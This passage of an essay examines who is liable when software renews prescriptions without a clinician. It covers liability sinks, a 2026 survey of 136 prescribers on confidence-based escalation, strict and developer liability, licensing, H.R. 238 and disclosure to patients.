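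Danaher, in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, suggests that some gaps are welcome because machines can sometimes usefully relieve people of responsibility for tragic choices. The idea is appealing when two patients need the last intensive care bed and either decision will haunt the doctor who makes it. But the overdue blood test involved no tragic choice, and a clinic should not be able to escape blame for an avoidable mistake by giving the decision to software.

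### Doctors who absorb the blame

Closing a gap in responsibility can create another injustice if the law gives the duty to whoever is nearest. Lawton and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a clinician who absorbs the legal consequences of software they neither designed nor fully understand, much as a heat sink draws heat away from a computer chip. They were writing mainly about software that advises doctors. They argue that doctors absorb the liability because a negligence claim against a doctor needs less evidence than a product claim and avoids arguments about opaque code, and because the doctor's employer can usually pay. A doctor who loses can ask the developer to contribute, but the developer may have excluded this in its contract.

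They compare this to driving. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than a second before the first impact, too late for the driver to act. They think British law would probably still hold the driver liable.

Doctors expect to be held responsible. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 interview study about psychiatry, one participant predicted that "ultimately, it's still going to be the doctor". Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians often blame themselves after a patient comes to harm, which sometimes seriously affects their mental health. They may find it harder to recover if nobody can explain what the software did, because they can't learn from the mistake.

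This problem can persist even when software acts without a clinician, because Utah's pilots still put a doctor's name on every prescription. Whether that is fair depends on what the doctor could have changed. The medical director could have refused to raise the limit, so holding him partly responsible is reasonable. The woman's own doctor did not choose the software or hear about the renewal. If she sues him because he is the only doctor whose name she knows, he becomes a liability sink.

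### What 136 prescribers said

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of American prescribers about software that issues prescriptions without a physician reviewing each one. The researchers sent the anonymous online survey through email lists at several institutions and analysed 136 responses, three-quarters from physicians and nearly all the rest from nurse practitioners. About 86% of respondents already used AI at work, so unfamiliarity with AI doesn't explain their answers.

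Support for prescribing without a clinician's sign-off was low:

| Type of prescription | Support for patients without complex conditions | Support for medically complex patients |
|---|---|---|
| Refill of a low-risk drug | 23.5% | 14% |
| Refill of a high-risk drug | 5% or less | 5% or less |
| New prescription, low- or high-risk | 5% or less | 5% or less |

The survey then described software that stops and sends a case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. That confidence must be calibrated, so that the software is right about 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. About 67% of respondents would not permit AI to prescribe without this safeguard. On a five-point safety scale, where 3 meant as safe as software that never escalates, they gave calibrated software an average of 3.71 and uncalibrated software 2.06. They apparently considered unreliable escalation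 worse than none, perhaps because it gives false reassurance.

Only 5.3% wanted the AI company to set the confidence level. No single alternative won a majority, but a combined 59.5% chose a regulator, an independent clinical board or another body representing several groups.

Respondents' preferences also depended on why the software was uncertain. When several drugs were defensible, 71.0% wanted to see the options with the software's confidence in each, and 15.3% wanted only the patient's data. When the software had little data on similar patients, 36.9% wanted the list of options and 46.9% wanted only the patient's data. LaRocco and colleagues favour withholding a recommendation in the second case, so that clinicians do not defer to advice with no sound basis.

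A survey about blame used four versions of a case in which a patient had a serious reaction to a new drug prescribed by AI. In two versions, the software neither reported its confidence nor escalated the case. In the other two, it did both, and a clinician agreed with the prescription and recorded why. Within each pair, the software's confidence was low in one version and high in the other. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

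In every version, participants gave the three organisations more responsibility on average than the two individuals. The difference was smallest, though still statistically significant (p = 0.017), when the software had escalated with low confidence. But this comparison does not show that participants held the clinician less responsible than the organisations, because it averages the clinician's score with the patient's, which was always the lowest. If each organisation scored 3, the clinician 4 and the patient 1, the individuals would average 2.5, below the organisations' average of 3, even though the clinician scored highest.

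Respondents held clinicians who had agreed with a prescription slightly more responsible, by 0.16 points, when the software had been unsure than when it had been confident. LaRocco and colleagues interpret this as clinicians accepting more responsibility when they can make a real judgement. That is plausible, but the difference is small and the analysis was exploratory. The vignettes also always combined telling the clinician the software's confidence with giving them the decision, so the survey can't separate the two effects. Respondents were rating an imaginary colleague and might be less willing to accept liability themselves. One wrote that if clinicians bore any responsibility, "I would never want to use AI."

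Most respondents to the survey came from a single university-associated hospital system, and LaRocco and colleagues suspect that people with negative views were more likely to answer. Even if the 136 respondents had been a random sample, the 23.5% support for simple refills would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The survey is decent evidence that many prescribers see refills differently from new prescriptions, but poor evidence of the exact level of national support.

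Escalation based on confidence, the safeguard respondents wanted most, might not have helped the woman. Her nineteen-month-old test satisfied the clinic's rule, so there was no reason for the software to report low confidence. Such escalation can catch cases in which the software's confidence is low, but not a bad rule that it applies correctly. A record of each decision, which LaRocco and colleagues also recommend, would at least have shown her lawyer which rule the software had applied.

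### Developer liability, strict liability and insurance

AMA policy would put liability on whoever is best placed to know a system's risks and prevent harm. The AMA expects developers of autonomous clinical systems to accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses, and to carry suitable insurance. Under the policy, an organisation is liable if it requires clinicians to use a system in a way that stops them reducing the risk. The AMA represents doctors and has an obvious interest in moving liability away from them, but developers do see errors from many clinics and can correct them all at once. The policy is less clear about the woman's case. The software did what the clinic had set it to do, so the developer could deny that its system had failed, and the clinic was better placed to prevent the mistake.

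Iong would start by making a hospital or company that uses fully autonomous AI strictly liable for harm from the AI's clinical actions. The law would require or encourage the deployer to insure or to get a promise of repayment from the manufacturer. Developers would remain liable for defects and might have a continuing duty to monitor their software. The woman would avoid most of the arguments about doctors' duties, corporate negligence and whether software is a product. The clinic would also pay for risks from which it profits, though Iong acknowledges that liability on this scale could discourage hospitals from using good software.

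Good treatment can also harm people. Lisinopril occasionally causes dangerous swelling of the face and throat, and a doctor who prescribed it carefully would owe the patient nothing. If strict liability covered every harm, a clinic that used software would have to pay for the same injury. Suppose 100,000 renewals lead to 40 serious injuries, each costing $100,000, and competent care would have prevented 10 of them. Compensating all 40 would add $40 to the cost of each renewal, while compensating only those 10 would add $10. The higher cost could drive out software that is safer than the doctors it replaces.

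It seems better to limit strict liability to injuries that competent care would have prevented. The woman would still have to prove that a doctor should have asked for a blood test and that the test would have helped, but not which person or company had failed.

Compulsory insurance would ensure that a small company could pay such claims, and insurers might refuse to cover software without proper records and testing. Sheppard Mullin's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery*, a law firm's note on the Doctronic pilot, suggests that the pilot's malpractice cover for AI decisions may influence how courts and regulators assign responsibility. But insurers base premiums on claims, so if most injured patients never learn that software was involved, insurers will have little reason to charge a careless clinic more.

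### Licensing the software

Some people have proposed licensing clinical software much as states license doctors. A board could require it to pass tests, restrict it to certain drugs, collect reports of harm and suspend it. Suspension might work better for software than for doctors, because one order could stop every copy at once. But the threat of losing a licence deters only the company that would lose the income, not the software itself, so the licence should name the company and a person within it who has to explain failures to the board.

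H.R. 238, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would do much less. The bill, introduced in the US House of Representatives, would let AI count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs under federal law. Its text requires authorisation by both a state and the FDA, although LaRocco and colleagues describe it as requiring only one or the other. States could therefore insist on strong conditions before authorising an AI, but the bill itself creates no duty of loyalty, insurance requirement or disciplinary process. It would leave each state to decide who has the duties that come with prescribing.

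Making the software a legal person that patients could sue would be worse, and no jurisdiction has done it. Iong rejects the idea because any penalty would fall on the owners or users, while the people who built the software could use its legal status to avoid responsibility.

### Patients who never learn that software decided

Legal remedies do not help a patient who does not know she has a claim. She might reasonably think, for example, that her tablets had stopped suiting her. In many American states, the time limit for suing starts when a patient discovers, or should have discovered, the injury and its likely cause. If the clinic has not told her about the software, she may spend that time asking people who cannot tell her what happened.

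*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes this problem in sub-Saharan Africa. Tanzania has used software called CAD4TB to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis where radiologists are scarce. In an early study there, the software scored a patient with tuberculosis higher than one without it about 84% of the time. Brown and Yamoah report that patients may be classified without a clinician reading the X-ray, are not told that AI analysed it and have no formal way to ask for a human check. A patient whom the software wrongly clears can go home untreated and infect other people. The paper raises similar concerns about screening in Zambia, and about chatbots in Ghana that advise people by mobile phone on whether to seek care.

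Their evidence comes from published accounts of these programmes, not from interviews with patients, and they acknowledge that nobody has systematically studied what patients there understand. Some clinics may explain more than the documents suggest. Withdrawing the software would not help patients where there is no radiologist to replace it. But clinics don't need a radiologist to tell people that software read their X-ray and how often it is wrong.

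American disclosure law mostly assumes that a doctor is present. Zhao and Wang cite *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), which based disclosure on what patients need to know, and *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), which required doctors to disclose their financial interests. A patient would surely want to know that her clinic had doubled the time limit on blood tests to save its doctors' time, but no doctor saw her renewal, so none could have told her. California now requires notice and a way to reach a person when generative AI writes clinical messages to patients. A renewal program that works through fixed questions might fall outside that law. European data protection law is broader, since it entitles people to know about automated decisions covered by Article 22 and to get meaningful information about the logic involved.

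A useful notice could be short. The woman's prescription might have come with a message saying that software had renewed it, no clinician had reviewed it, her last blood test was nineteen months old, and she could ask for a free check by a doctor. She would then have had seven weeks to ask for a blood test.
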